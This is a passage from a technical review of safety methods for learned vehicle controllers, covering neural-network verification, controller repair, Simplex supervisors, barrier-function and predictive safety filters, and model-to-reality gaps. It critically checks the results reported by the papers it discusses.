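He et al. trained a robot with TD3 under a limit on the conditional value at risk of its time spent within 0.5 m of an obstacle. For each state along the test drives, they then computed the range of commands the policy could give if its inputs were slightly wrong. They simulated each of nine commands from that range for one control interval and rated the state safe if none caused a collision. They say this does not prove closed-loop safety.

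They report that the check reveals risks that average cost does not. One competing algorithm, RCPO, had the lowest average cost but more collisions than their own policy (4.0% against 1.7%), and fewer of its states passed the check (97.4% against 99.1%). However, the difference in collisions is smaller than the variation between training runs, and their results for plain TD3 show the opposite pattern. TD3, trained without any safety constraint, passed the check in 98.4% of states, more than RCPO, yet it collided in 15% of drives.

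The likely reason is that the pass rate is an average over states, and a drive can end in a collision after many safe states. Even in the drives where their own policy crashed, 94.4% of states passed. When they moved this policy to a real robot, collisions rose to 8%, but the pass rate stayed at about 99%. Using the pass rate as a stopping rule would therefore have the same problem as using average error.

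The safety constraint did not make the robot worse at its task. The robot reached its goal in 98.3% of drives, compared with 64% to 90% for the other algorithms.

### Letting the verifier end the training

Clement and colleagues train a certificate rather than a policy. The policy is a fixed linear steering rule, and the certificate is a network V that approximates a Hamilton-Jacobi value function. In their convention, V is zero or less at safe states. It has to meet two conditions:

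- Wherever V is zero or less, the vehicle is within its limits.
- Wherever V is zero or less, it is still zero or less after the next step.

Together these conditions make the set where V ≤ 0 a safe invariant set. Any state that breaks either condition is a counterexample. An earlier method finds counterexamples by starting from sampled states and moving towards larger violations, which tends to produce isolated points. Clement and colleagues instead look for whole regions of counterexamples. They label random states as violating or not, then fit many decision trees that divide the state space into boxes. They keep the boxes that the trees consistently classify as violating, aiming to cover a chosen share of all violations, such as 95%. They then draw states from these boxes, check that each one is a violation, and use the confirmed violations in training.

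When several rounds produce no new counterexample, an exact verifier checks V. Training ends if the verifier proves both conditions, but if it finds a violation, training continues with the violating state added to the training data.

The path-following task uses a model car at one-tenth scale, whose state consists of d, θ and the free space on either side. The earlier method produced no certificate within 150 minutes. The new method took 29 minutes on average, with about six calls to the verifier, and its certified set contained 62% of the states from which the steering rule is actually safe. On a robot arm, the new method raised this share from 49% to 70%. On a cart that balances a pole, the share was about 45% with either method because boxes fit the curved edge of the safe region badly, but the new method trained four times as fast. On the robot arm, training with boxes produced a certificate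 after about 2,100 rounds, while training with random samples instead had produced none after 5,000.

The certificate's proof applies only to a neural network that imitates the car, in a corridor of constant width. Clement and colleagues then simulated five drives with obstacles, disturbances and a steering delay, which the proof doesn't cover. The car collided in four of them when it used the certified steering rule. It had no collisions when pure pursuit steered and the certificate was used to decide when to override it, though five drives without a collision rule out only collision rates above 45%. Overrides took up 58% of the driving on average. On a real track without obstacles, the car followed its path closely.

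### Repairing a controller where verification fails

If a trained policy fails verification, an engineer could train it further on the counterexamples. But the network uses the same weights for all states, so fixing a failure at one corner can cause a new one at another.

Kresse and colleagues avoid this with a controller that divides the state space into a finite number of cells and gives one fixed command in each. Reinforcement learning trains it in the usual way, but the finished controller is a logic circuit. A patch can change the command in one cell without affecting any other.

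Their procedure computes reachable sets forward in time until one touches the unsafe region, then looks for another command in the cell where this happened. Sometimes it is too late for any command to help, as when a robot is 0.8 m from its path and heading outwards at full speed. The procedure then goes back one step and looks for a command that keeps the vehicle safe for one step longer, repeating this as needed. Different failures may need different commands in the same cell, so a solver searches for one assignment of commands to cells that resolves all the failures and stays close to the original controller.

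A patch doesn't change the other cells, but it can send the vehicle into cells it didn't visit before. The procedure therefore recomputes the reachable sets from the first step that the change affects. It ends with a proof for unlimited time if the reachable set fits inside that of the previous step, or with a proof for a fixed horizon. It can also end by reporting that it found no repair.

Unlike counterexample-guided training, this procedure always ends, because finitely many cells and commands allow only finitely many controllers, and each repair rules out the one that just failed.

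In the cruise-control task, the procedure repaired all five controllers and proved that they never hit the car ahead from any state in the starting set. The average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861. Nearly all of that gain comes from avoiding collisions, each of which carries a 2,000-point penalty. The worst controller crashed in 33.4% of drives, and its repaired version earned an average of 3,916. If its safe drives had already earned that much before the repair, its average would have been 0.666 × 3,916 − 0.334 × 2,000, or about 1,940, which is close to the measured 1,957. The repair therefore seems to have barely lowered the reward on drives that were already safe.

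Further training did worse than patching on this task. When Kresse and colleagues retrained the same controllers on counterexamples mixed with 100,000 safe examples, they also obtained proofs, but the commands changed nine times as much on average as with the patches. They also retrained a conventional network for 200,000 steps with a reward based on its smallest distance from the car ahead. The reward fell sharply in some runs, and every checkpoint they tested still had collisions.

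In a second task, a simulated car steers past two obstacles. The controller had no failures in 1,000 drives, but the verifier found a possible collision at the third step. After a 42-second repair that changed 39 cells, the verifier could prove the controller safe. Kresse and colleagues can't tell whether the original controller had a rare fault or the verifier's bounds were too loose. If the bounds were too loose, the repair changed a safe controller only so that its safety could be proved.

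### Are the controllers small only because the verifier needs them to be?

Verification largely limits training to small networks. He et al. chose 26 hidden units so that their verification tool could cope, and they name this as a limitation. They gave the competing algorithms the same small network, so their comparison doesn't show how a larger policy without verification would have performed. The certificates of Clement et al. are networks with two layers of 32 units. When the width was doubled to 64, training on a pendulum reached a certificate in about 500 rounds instead of 1,600, but a pendulum has only two state variables.

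Kresse and colleagues provide some evidence of how a verifiable design affects performance. In a spacecraft-docking task, their three controllers earned rewards of 2.99 to 3.07, against 3.10 for a conventional network, but this difference was within the spread between attempts. In cruise control, four of their five controllers crashed more often than a conventional network, which crashed in 12.7% of drives. After the repair, they were safer and earned higher rewards than that network, but it had not been repaired.

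Network size may be a smaller obstacle for this kind of controller than the number of state variables. The docking proofs cover more than 850 time steps, compared with 100 in the tests by Nath and colleagues. They took between 15 minutes and a little over an hour. But no task in the study has more than four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues call larger systems the most important remaining challenge.

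### What the verified property leaves out

A policy that passes verification may still behave badly in ways the requirement doesn't cover. For example, a robot that stops on its path and stays there never exceeds a deviation limit. Training can produce such a policy, as it did for Chin and colleagues' underwater vehicle, which stopped at a corner of the pipeline. The requirement therefore also has to include progress. The docking proofs include it by covering the spacecraft's motion until it arrives, and Xu and colleagues count a drive as a success only if the car reaches its target.

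The cruise-control proof is narrower. It establishes that the car never hits the one ahead, but does not cover the car behind or passenger comfort. In one version, the repair could only replace a command with full braking, which in this benchmark means 100 m/s², about ten times what an ordinary car can manage. The solver is designed to favor small changes, which limits how often this happens, but this version still altered the command in about 13% of states. Kresse and colleagues do not report the reward for this version. An engineer would still have to include a real car's braking limit in the verification.

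The requirements for a sidewalk robot might include the 1 m limit, steady progress and a maximum turn rate. Each added requirement leaves fewer acceptable policies, so the loop is more likely to run on without a result. The repair procedure would stop instead of running on, but its failure doesn't prove that the requirements conflict. The reachable sets may be too loose, or the search may have tried too few commands.

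## Can a supervisor keep an unverified controller near the path?

Verifiers can handle only small policies, and every retrained policy needs a new proof. A supervisor avoids both problems by overriding the policy when a command could take the vehicle beyond its deviation limit. The safety argument then covers only the supervisor and its simpler fallback controller, so the policy can be of any size or quality.

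Jäger and colleagues built such a supervisor for their delivery robot. In simulation, it kept the robot within 1 m of the path with both policies, including the one they had stopped training early. But on the track with sharp corners, the robot strayed further than their analysis predicted, and it was no faster than with the fallback controller alone.

### The Simplex architecture

The supervised design follows the Simplex architecture, which combines a high-performance controller that has no safety guarantee, a fallback controller, and a supervisor that chooses which one drives. Engineers first used the architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical systems and to update controllers during operation, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

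The supervisor relies on a recoverable region, a set of states from which the fallback controller keeps the vehicle safe indefinitely. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a rover whose fallback controller only brakes. At speed v and braking rate a, the rover stops within a distance of v²/(2a), so its recoverable region contains every state in which the nearest obstacle is further away than that. At 1 m/s, with braking at 1 m/s², the distance is 0.5 m.

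The policy may drive as long as its next command keeps the vehicle in the recoverable region. To check this, the supervisor can simulate one time step, or compute a reachable set for that step if the vehicle model is uncertain. Alternatively, it can shrink the region by the most that the state can change in one step and switch controllers when the vehicle leaves the smaller region. This second method takes almost no computation during the drive.

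A separate rule determines when the policy gets control back. Phan and colleagues say that in the traditional design it never does. Handing control back too early can make the two controllers alternate rapidly, and errors can grow under this switching even if each controller is stable by itself. Many designs therefore impose a waiting period, called a dwell time, in which the fallback controller settles the vehicle. Phan and colleagues instead simulate the policy for a number of steps and hand control back if it would not trigger the supervisor during them. They note that this choice does not affect safety, because the supervisor can take over again at any step.

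### A supervisor for the delivery robot

Jäger and colleagues chose pure pursuit as the fallback controller, with a lookahead of 1 m and a top speed of 0.5 m/s. At that speed, the robot's minimum turning radius is 1 m instead of 2 m.

The recoverable region was found by simulating the fallback controller from 11,907 starting states. These combined 21 distances of up to 1 m either side of the path, 63 heading errors of up to 90 degrees either way, and nine positions along the path. Each start was run on 100 random paths, for a total of 1,190,700 simulations of 15 seconds each. The robot counted as recovered if it came within 0.1 m of the path and stayed there for at least 1.5 seconds.

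Some runs failed this test. In the failed run that limited the region most, the robot started 0.5 m from the path and almost parallel to it, then swung from side to side. The swings shrank too slowly to meet the criterion. Jäger and colleagues cut the region back to exclude such starts. From the remaining states, the robot never strayed more than 0.681 m from the path.

The threshold was lowered to 0.631 m because the robot can move up to 5 cm in one control period of 0.05 s. The supervisor switches when the robot reaches a combination of distance and heading error from which the simulated robot later strayed more than 0.631 m from the path, so it can switch while the robot is still closer than that. In one run, it switched while the robot was on an almost straight stretch, because the early-stopped policy had weaved across the path at 30 degrees. The waiting time was set to 12.45 s, the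 time taken by the slowest recovery from inside the smaller region.

Jäger and colleagues call this a reachability analysis, but it is a finite set of simulations, so it is a test and not a proof. The 5 cm margin covers the change in position during one control period, but it omits the 0.025 radians the robot can turn in that time, which affects later deviation. The simulated robot also never exceeds 0.5 m/s, while the real one may be driving at 1 m/s when the supervisor acts. If the real robot slowed evenly to 0.5 m/s over half a second, it would travel 12.5 cm further than the simulation assumes, which would add about 6 cm to the deviation at a heading error of 30 degrees.

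### Results on the two tracks

The table compares each policy with and without the supervisor over 30 simulated runs per track.

| Track | Controller | Mean error (m) | Largest error (m) | Mean speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | Fully trained policy | 0.305 | 1.375 | 0.730 |
| Square | Fully trained, supervised | 0.182 | 0.708 | 0.492 |
| Square | Early-stopped policy | 1.092 | 2.753 | 0.805 |
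| Square | Early-stopped, supervised | 0.198 | 0.936 | 0.500 |
| Square | Fallback controller alone | 0.164 | 0.539 | 0.490 |
| Curved | Fully trained policy | 0.059 | 0.227 | 0.544 |
| Curved | Fully trained, supervised | 0.058 | 0.192 | 0.543 |
| Curved | Early-stopped policy | 0.838 | 2.875 | 0.784 |
| Curved | Early-stopped, supervised | 0.165 | 0.589 | 0.589 |
| Curved | Fallback controller alone | 0.067 | 0.202 | 0.498 |

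The supervised robot never exceeded the 1 m limit, but on the square track its largest error with both policies exceeded the predicted worst case of 0.681 m. Jäger and colleagues write that the supervisor kept the error below 0.9 m, but their table gives 0.936 m, which they attribute to sharp corners that their analysis had not covered. The 1 m limit therefore held in the tests but was not proved, and 30 runs without a violation on the square track rule out only violation rates above 9.5% there.

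The switching rule assumes that the robot's state changes only slightly in one control period. At a right-angled corner, the heading error can jump from zero to 90 degrees. The robot then goes from well inside the recoverable region to far outside it, without passing through the margin where the supervisor is supposed to act.

If the policy drives straight up to the corner, the fallback controller must make the whole turn from there, and on a circle of 1 m radius it ends up 1 m off the path. When the fallback controller drives alone, its lookahead makes it start turning before the corner. The measured 0.936 m is close to this worst case, and one more control period at full speed would add 5 cm. The design does not rule out a violation at such a corner.

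### What the learned controller adds

On the square track, the learned controller gave practically no benefit. The robot averaged 0.492 m/s with the fully trained policy and the supervisor, compared with 0.490 m/s with the fallback controller alone. The fallback controller alone had smaller mean and maximum errors.

The waiting time probably explains this. The robot covers about 6.2 m in 12.45 seconds at 0.5 m/s, and the track's straight segments are only 7.5 m or 10 m long. If every corner triggers the supervisor, the policy gets control back between one and four metres before the next corner.

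On the curved track, Jäger and colleagues conclude that the supervisor did not need to intervene with the fully trained policy, because the speed barely changed. The drop in the policy's largest error from 0.227 m to 0.192 m was therefore probably chance. The policy was of some use here, since the robot drove 9% faster than with the fallback controller, with about the same errors. But regulated pure pursuit, also written by hand, drove almost twice as fast on both tracks and stayed within the limit.

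The supervisor is easier to justify as a safeguard for experiments, and Jäger and colleagues mainly want a safe test bed for new planners and controllers. On the curved track, the supervisor reduced the early-stopped policy's largest error from 2.875 m to 0.589 m, and the robot still drove 18% faster than with the fallback controller. They also ran the policy with the supervisor on the real robot, but published a video rather than measurements.

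### Enlarging the recoverable region

A larger recoverable region would leave the policy in control for longer. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) uses several fallback controllers for a path-tracking robot, and its supervisor constructs a recoverable region for the current situation. In tests, including some on a physical robot, the system remained safe with deliberately introduced faults and with a main controller that had learned by imitation.

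The region can also grow during the drive. In *An adaptive, provable correct simplex architecture*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues (2025) simulate a race car whose fallback controller steers to the middle of the track, turns parallel to it and stops. They use reachability analysis to prove that this keeps the car on the track from an initial region. They point out that many papers on Simplex assume such a proof, without which the guarantee is lost.

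When a command would take the car out of the known region, the program tries to prove that the fallback controller could still recover. This takes less than a second. If the proof succeeds, the program adds the new states to the region, along with a box of similar states around them. With larger boxes, the program needs fewer proofs, but they fail more often. Over 15,000 control cycles, quadrupling the box size reduced additions from 2,945 to 803 but raised fallback interventions from 123 to 268.

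The unverified controller in these experiments was pure pursuit, which Jäger and colleagues use as their fallback. A fallback controller is trustworthy because someone has analysed it for the specific vehicle and path, and a simple design only makes that analysis easier.

### Correcting a command instead of switching

A safety filter leaves the policy in control but changes its command when necessary, by as little as possible. Many filters use a control barrier function h, which is zero or more at every state in a chosen safe set. The filter picks the command closest to the policy's for which

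rate of change of h ≥ −α h

where α is a positive constant. Far inside the safe set, h may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and at the edge it may not fall at all, so the vehicle cannot leave.

For the delivery robot, the obvious choice is h = 1 − d, the distance left before the limit. It fails because the turn rate does not appear in the equation for d, so the condition places no restriction on the steering. The function has to include the heading. On a straight path at 1 m/s, this one guards the limit on the left:

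h = 0.5 (1 − d) − θ

The closer the robot is to the limit, the less it may head towards it, and at the limit it may not head outwards at all. With α = 1, the condition becomes

ω ≤ 0.5 (1 − d) − θ − 0.5 sin θ

Suppose the robot is 0.6 m to the left of the path, with a heading error of 0.1 radians to the left. The right-hand side is 0.05, so the filter cuts a left turn of 0.3 radians per second to 0.05 and lets any right turn through. If the heading error is 0.2 radians instead, h is zero, and the robot must turn right at at least 0.1 radians per second. A mirror-image condition enforces the limit on the right.

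The factor 0.5 accounts for the robot's turn limit. With a factor of 1, a robot on the path with a heading error of 1 radian would be at the edge of the safe set and would have to turn at 0.84 radians per second, but its limit is 0.5. The smaller factor makes the filter cautious enough to exclude a robot that is 0.6 m from the path with a heading error of 0.4 radians, even though a tight right turn would keep it within 0.76 m.

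A filter needs no waiting time, but it can have side effects. In *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) warn that adding a filter can make a system circle endlessly, settle in the wrong place or drift away without limit, even if the original controller was stable. In the example, suppose a faulty policy always commands a full left turn. The filtered robot approaches the 1 m limit smoothly and then drives alongside its path at that distance for the rest of the trip. This is safe, but pure pursuit would have brought the robot back to the path. Chen and colleagues tune the controller and the filter together, so far for linear systems, and this removed some of the unwanted resting points in their obstacle-avoidance simulations.

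Another remedy is to tighten the bound on tracking error over time. *Prescribed Performance Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Roundabout Navigation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) combines barrier functions with a bound that shrinks exponentially from a starting width to a final one. A bound that shrank from 1 m to 0.2 m would force the robot in the example back towards its path, provided it could turn fast enough.

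A suitable h is harder to find for a fast car, which has more state variables. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) derives one for a six-variable car model from the set of states in which a model predictive controller can find a permitted solution. A neural network that approximates this function takes 1/128 of the time per query, but its error weakens the guarantee. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) uses eight variables for a racing car that must stay within 3 m of the centreline. Speed is one of them, because the car must enter each turn slowly enough to get round it.

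Filters have also worked against a human opponent. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026), a professional driver tried to steer a full-size electric car out of its corridor on a closed test area. Near the edge, the filter often reversed the driver's steering instead of just reducing it, as the formula above does when h reaches zero.

### Planning a few steps ahead

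A predictive safety filter does not need a formula for h. At each time step, it searches for a sequence of commands that keeps the predicted motion within the limits and whose first command is as close as possible to the policy's. The vehicle carries out that first command, and the filter then plans again.

Zhou, Zarrouki and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter*, applied this to a simulated car that drifts round a tightening bend with its rear tyres sliding, starting at 60 km/h. A policy trained with DDPG outputs the curvature the car should follow and an estimate of the road's friction. Another controller turns these into steering and drive force. The filter adjusts only the curvature κ. It minimises

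10 (κ₀ − κ of the policy)² + the sum of squared changes in κ

over ten steps, while keeping the predicted cross-track error below 1.5 m and the heading error below 0.2 radians.

With the filter, the policy's mean cross-track error was 26.0% lower than that of the same kind of policy trained and run without one. Its mean heading error was 41.7% lower and its maximum heading error 27.3% lower. Zhou and colleagues do not report the change in maximum cross-track error for this comparison, although it is the best measure of how well the filter enforces its 1.5 m limit. They report it only against a model predictive planner, where the maximum was 19.2% lower and the mean 49.6% lower. These results come from a single 18-second manoeuvre. They also combine two effects, because the filter changed both how the policy trained and how the car drove afterwards.

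The filter did not always enforce its limit. Early in training, it changed the policy's commands heavily, but the cross-track error still grew past 5 m, which ended the episode. One likely reason is that the optimisation covers only ten steps. A plan can stay within the 1.5 m limit for all ten steps but end in a state from which the car cannot avoid breaking it. The usual remedy is to require every plan to end in an invariant set, but Zhou and colleagues' optimisation has no such condition. Their prediction also holds the car's speed and rotation constant, so it leaves out how the car responds to the corrected command.

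Zhou and colleagues suggest that engineers could remove the filter after enough training to save computing time, but an experiment by Phan and colleagues gives reason for caution. They trained policies to balance a pendulum, replacing every unrecoverable command with one from the fallback controller and having the policies learn from the replacements. When these policies later ran without the fallback controller, they produced an unrecoverable command in every one of 1,000 test runs. Other policies, which received a large penalty for each unrecoverable command, produced none. The reward used by Zhou and colleagues penalises large errors but not commands that the filter has to correct, so their policy may also have come to depend on the filter.

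### A band around a robust controller

Lelkó and Németh (2024), in *Optimal Motion Design for Autonomous Vehicles With Learning Aided Robust Control*, run the learned policy and a conventional controller at the same time. The car's steering command is

u = u_R + Δ

where u_R comes from the conventional controller and Δ is a correction of at most 0.164 radians (9.4 degrees) either way. The supervisor chooses the Δ that brings u closest to the policy's command while the predicted cross-track error stays below 0.92 m. If no Δ satisfies this, it sets Δ to zero and brakes fully.

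The conventional controller uses H∞ control, a design method that treats Δ as a disturbance and limits how strongly disturbances affect the error. The design therefore accounts for any correction within the band, whatever the policy does. A wider band gives the policy more freedom but makes the controller less robust. Lelkó and Németh widened the band until the measure of robustness reached 0.99, just under its permitted limit of 1.

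The H∞ guarantee limits a root mean square, however, so it does not bound the largest deviation. The supervisor's limit of 0.92 m is the largest error observed in simulations of the conventional controller. This limit is generous for the test vehicle, a one-tenth-scale car, because it corresponds to 9.2 m at full size.

To save time, the supervisor first checks the policy's command and solves the optimisation only if that command fails. However, if the command passes but lies outside the band, the supervisor trims it to fit, so the car carries out a command that the supervisor has not checked.

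On an indoor track, the policy alone completed one lap in 11.05 seconds and left the track on the next. With the supervisor, the car completed both laps, but the first took 14.24 seconds, 29% longer than without it. The supervisor accepted most of the policy's steering and mainly reduced its speed, so in this drive the car may have stayed on the track largely because it slowed down.

### A machine-checked waypoint follower

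In *Formally Verified Safety Net for Waypoint Navigation Neural Network Controllers*, Kopylov, Mitsch and colleagues replaced simulations with a mathematical proof that a computer checks step by step. Their off-road vehicle, which the US Army uses for research, drives from one waypoint to the next. Each waypoint specifies a position, heading, maximum speed and error margin.

A vehicle can't reach every waypoint from every state. If its tightest circle has a radius of 5 m, it cannot reach a point 2 m directly to its left without driving round in a loop. Kopylov and colleagues describe the vehicle by the centres of its tightest left and right circles, which makes it much easier to state which waypoints are within reach. They define a set of safe states and a set of safe commands, and prove two theorems:

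- From a safe state, a safe command leads only to safe states.
- In every safe state, the vehicle has either reached the waypoint or has a safe command available.

Together, the theorems guarantee that the vehicle can always continue safely to the waypoint, without a time limit. A tool turns the definitions into a short list of inequalities. The supervisor checks each command from the neural network against these inequalities and substitutes a safe command if the check fails. The proof took several months, but each check takes almost no computing time.

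The theorems do not bound the cross-track error between waypoints, because Kopylov and colleagues do not specify the vehicle's route between them. The planner therefore has to place waypoints close together wherever the route matters. The proof also treats the vehicle as a point that can change its steering instantly. The supervisor worked in a simulation with similar assumptions, but the real vehicle's behavior differs too much from those assumptions for the supervisor to apply to it yet.

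A strict check of this kind can also intervene too often. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) tested a similar check on a simulated race car and found that it raised alarms on a track where the car stayed close to the centreline. One cause was that the check did not accept a gentle correction of a large deviation as steering towards the waypoint. They therefore added a reachability computation, which finds the set of positions the car could reach in the next few moments. The fallback controller takes over only if this set touches an obstacle or the edge of the track.

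Lin and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the Stanley controller. The car ran off two tracks whose bends differed from those in the training data, but stayed on both when the supervisor was added. The fallback, a model predictive controller, steers toward a state that passes both checks. The program searches for this state by sampling commands close to the last safe one, so it can fail to find one, which Lin and colleagues name as a limitation.

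### A safe recovery must exist

None of these supervisors relies on information about the policy's weights, so an engineer can retrain the policy without repeating the safety analysis. But each supervisor depends on a model of the vehicle and on some way to recover.

| Design | Assumption about the vehicle | Recovery | Evidence for the recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jäger and colleagues | Speed and turn rate change instantly | Pure pursuit at 0.5 m/s | Simulations on random paths |
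| Maderbacher and colleagues | Speed changes instantly | Drive to the middle and stop | Proof for the model |
| Zhou and colleagues | Speed and rotation stay constant for ten steps | A new ten-step plan | None beyond the ten steps |
| Lelkó and Németh | Tyre forces grow in proportion to sideways slip | Robust controller and full braking | Simulations and a short prediction |
| Kopylov and colleagues | Steering changes instantly, turning radius known | A safe command towards the waypoint | Proof for the model |

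All of these supervisors work only if a safe recovery still exists when they act. If the robot is heading outwards at full speed, intervening at 0.99 m from the path is too late.

Whether a recovery exists depends partly on the fallback controller. At 0.8 m from the path and heading 30 degrees outwards at full speed, the delivery robot cannot avoid a violation by steering. But if it can brake at 2 m/s², it travels 25 cm before stopping, which takes it 12.5 cm further out, to about 0.93 m from the path. A supervisor with braking as its fallback could allow the policy to reach this state, while one that relied on steering at full speed would have to intervene earlier. Stopping is a reasonable recovery for a sidewalk robot, but not for an aircraft in flight.

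Whether a supervisor can keep the vehicle near the path also depends on the path itself. If the planner moves the path or puts a corner in it, the vehicle can end up outside the recoverable region even without a control error. Kopylov and colleagues therefore treat the definition of a feasible path as a contract between planner and controller: the planner may issue only paths that the vehicle can provably follow. For the delivery robot, this would mean rounding off the corners of the square track. An arc with a radius of 1 m, the tightest the fallback controller can drive, passes 0.41 m inside the corner point, so the planner would need enough sidewalk there for the arc.

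## Does a result from a model hold for the real vehicle?

Proofs and simulations of a closed loop both describe a model's equations, so their results carry over to a real vehicle only if the model allows for everything the vehicle can do. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) gives the exact condition: at every time step, the set of outputs the model can reach must contain every output the vehicle can reach. If the model leaves out some of the vehicle's behavior, a property proved for the model may be false for the vehicle, but including behavior the vehicle doesn't have makes a proof harder to obtain.

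### Verified controllers on a real car

In an early case study, *Verifying the Safety of an Autonomous Racing Car*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) verified neural-network controllers for a one-tenth-scale car and then used them to drive the car. It went round right-angled turns in a hallway at up to 2.4 m/s. Ten times a second, the controller received laser-scanner measurements of the distance to the walls in 21 directions and chose a steering angle. In their model, they assumed constant throttle and no sideways slip.

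They trained twelve such controllers, six with DDPG and six with TD3. Each had to keep the car more than 0.3 m from every wall for seven seconds, starting from anywhere in a strip 20 cm wide. The verifier proved this for seven controllers, ran out of time on four and crashed on the remaining one.

Each controller then made ten runs in a real hallway of the same dimensions with most of the reflective surfaces covered, and ten more with them exposed. The table shows the number of runs in which the car didn't hit a wall.

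| Controllers | Surfaces covered | Surfaces exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

If the model had matched the hallway, the seven controllers with a proof would never have hit a wall, but one of them did in all ten runs with the surfaces exposed. In the covered hallway, the controllers without a proof did almost as well as those with one (90% against 91%), so the counts don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour there.

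The crashes happened because shiny surfaces deflected laser rays, which made the scanner register open space where there was a wall. The model did not include such faults. Ivanov and colleagues then simulated them by removing five rays near the corner, and the controller that had failed all ten real runs was safe in only 24% of the simulated runs. They could not train a controller that handled the missing rays.

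How hard it was to prove a controller safe was more informative than whether a proof existed. For the two proved DDPG controllers, the verifier had to cut the starting strip into 0.2 cm slices instead of 0.5 cm ones, a sign that small changes in the input had large effects. With the surfaces exposed, these two controllers were safe in 2 of 20 runs, while the five proved TD3 controllers were safe in 45 of 50. The training algorithm may explain this difference equally well, because the sixth TD3 controller, which has no proof, was safe in 9 of 10 runs.

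### Model errors as bounded disturbances

An engineer can add disturbances of limited size to a model and prove safety for all of them. For example, suppose the delivery robot follows a straight path at 1 m/s with the policy u = −d − 2θ. If it measures its position to within 3 cm and its heading to within 0.02 radians (about 1 degree), its turn rate is wrong by at most 0.03 + 2 × 0.02 = 0.07 radians per second. If the robot starts on the path, the Lyapunov function used earlier, V = 1.5d² + dθ + 0.5θ², bounds the cross-track error at about 0.13 m, while the true worst case is 0.07 m.

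If the path also bends, with a radius of at least 12.5 m, this adds a disturbance of up to 0.08 radians per second. The true worst case rises to 0.15 m and the bound to 0.27 m. The proof also no longer applies to this robot, even though the robot is still safe, because the set used in the proof now includes states where the policy commands up to 0.87 radians per second and the robot can manage only 0.5. The actual commands would stay below 0.3.

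At this speed, grip and gradient mostly affect braking. In the last section, a robot 0.8 m from its path and heading 30 degrees outwards could brake at 2 m/s² and stop 0.93 m from the path. On ice with a friction coefficient of 0.1, it could brake at only about 1 m/s² and would stop at 1.05 m. On dry ground, a 5% downhill gradient lengthens the stopping distance from 25 cm to 33 cm. The engineer can base the analysis on the worst grip the robot may meet, but then the supervisor has to start braking at 0.74 m from the path instead of 0.87 m, even on dry ground.

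Delay can make a stable controller unstable. If more than about 0.65 s passes between the measurement and the turn, the robot in the example swings across its path in growing arcs. For shorter delays, the engineer can treat the outdated measurement as a sensor error. The heading can change by 0.05 radians in 0.1 s, which makes the turn rate wrong by up to 0.1 radians per second, more than both sensor errors together. Treating the change as an error overstates the problem, because the change follows from commands the controller has already sent. The engineer can avoid this by adding those commands to the state, but each extra variable slows verification.

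A late command has a similar effect, since the robot keeps following the old one. Jäger and colleagues give their supervisor a 5 cm margin for a control period of 0.05 s. If an overloaded computer stretched one period to 0.5 s, the margin would have to be 50 cm, half the deviation limit.

For path shape, a limit on curvature covers smooth bends, but the planner still has to rule out right-angled corners.

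### Errors in the estimated state

Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, let an adversary choose the sensor error at every moment, much as Gupta and Hwang did with model error. If the true state is x, the policy π acts on x + e, where each component of e stays within a fixed bound. The value function V, the smallest margin the vehicle will have, then changes at the rate

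H = the minimum over all permitted e of ∇V · f(x, π(x + e))

where f is the vehicle's motion. For a simple steering rule they compute this minimum exactly. For a neural network, they first bound all the commands it could give for the permitted errors and let the adversary pick any command in that range, which is safe but pessimistic.

Lin and colleagues' first case is a simulated aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and must stay within 10 m of the runway's centreline. A neural network estimates both tracking errors from images taken by a camera on the wing. Lin and colleagues set bounds on the network's estimation errors to contain a chosen share of those found on test images from a flight simulator. Starting on the centreline, the aircraft was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds that contained up to 99.68% of the estimation errors. With bounds that contained 99.7%, some sequence of estimation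 errors could drive it off the runway.

Changing the two steering gains also made the aircraft safe at 99.7%. The analysis showed why other gains failed. When the controller responded too strongly to distance, the aircraft overcorrected if its position estimate was wrong, and when the controller responded too strongly to heading, the aircraft drifted while the estimate showed it as aligned.

The remaining 0.32% of errors matter on a real runway because a 20-second drive, at ten images a second, uses 200 images. If the errors were independent, about 47% of drives would include at least one error outside the bounds, and the proof would not cover those drives. However, a single bad image might do no harm, and the proof allows for far worse sequences of errors within the bounds than a real camera is likely to produce.

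In the second case, a simulated rover drives around obstacles in the dark. Its position error can grow by 0.1 m per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights, which resets the error to zero. From the reachable sets, Lin and colleagues calculated how long the rover can safely drive without headlights from each state, so it can save energy by using them only when necessary. They also simulated 10,000 drives with random errors from each state on their grid. These tests missed many states from which a collision was possible, probably because random errors partly cancel out, while dangerous ones build up in the same direction.

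The choice of method affects how much safe space the engineer loses. For a rover controlled by a network with two layers of 128 units, the region that the set-propagation tool NNV classified as possibly unsafe was 1.9 times as large as the region from a Hamilton-Jacobi method over half a second, and 3.2 times as large over two and a half seconds.

### A measured bound is a statistical claim

These proofs show that the vehicle is safe if the error stays below a given bound. Engineers usually get the bound from recordings. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* points out that they can check the model against those recordings but cannot prove that it contains all real behaviour. For example, if the bound is the largest error in 19 recorded runs, it has only the 95% conformal guarantee, however rigorous the rest of the proof is.

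*Reachability Analysis With Probabilistic Zonotopes* (2026) tests such bounds on a physical one-tenth-scale car. Sets designed to contain the car's position and heading 90%, 95% and 99% of the time contained 96.4%, 98.2% and 98.2% of a drive not used to estimate them. The last figure is just below its 99% target, but one miss in 56 would produce it, so the shortfall could be chance. Bounds estimated from a single run were too narrow to hold for other runs, so the researchers had to pool several.

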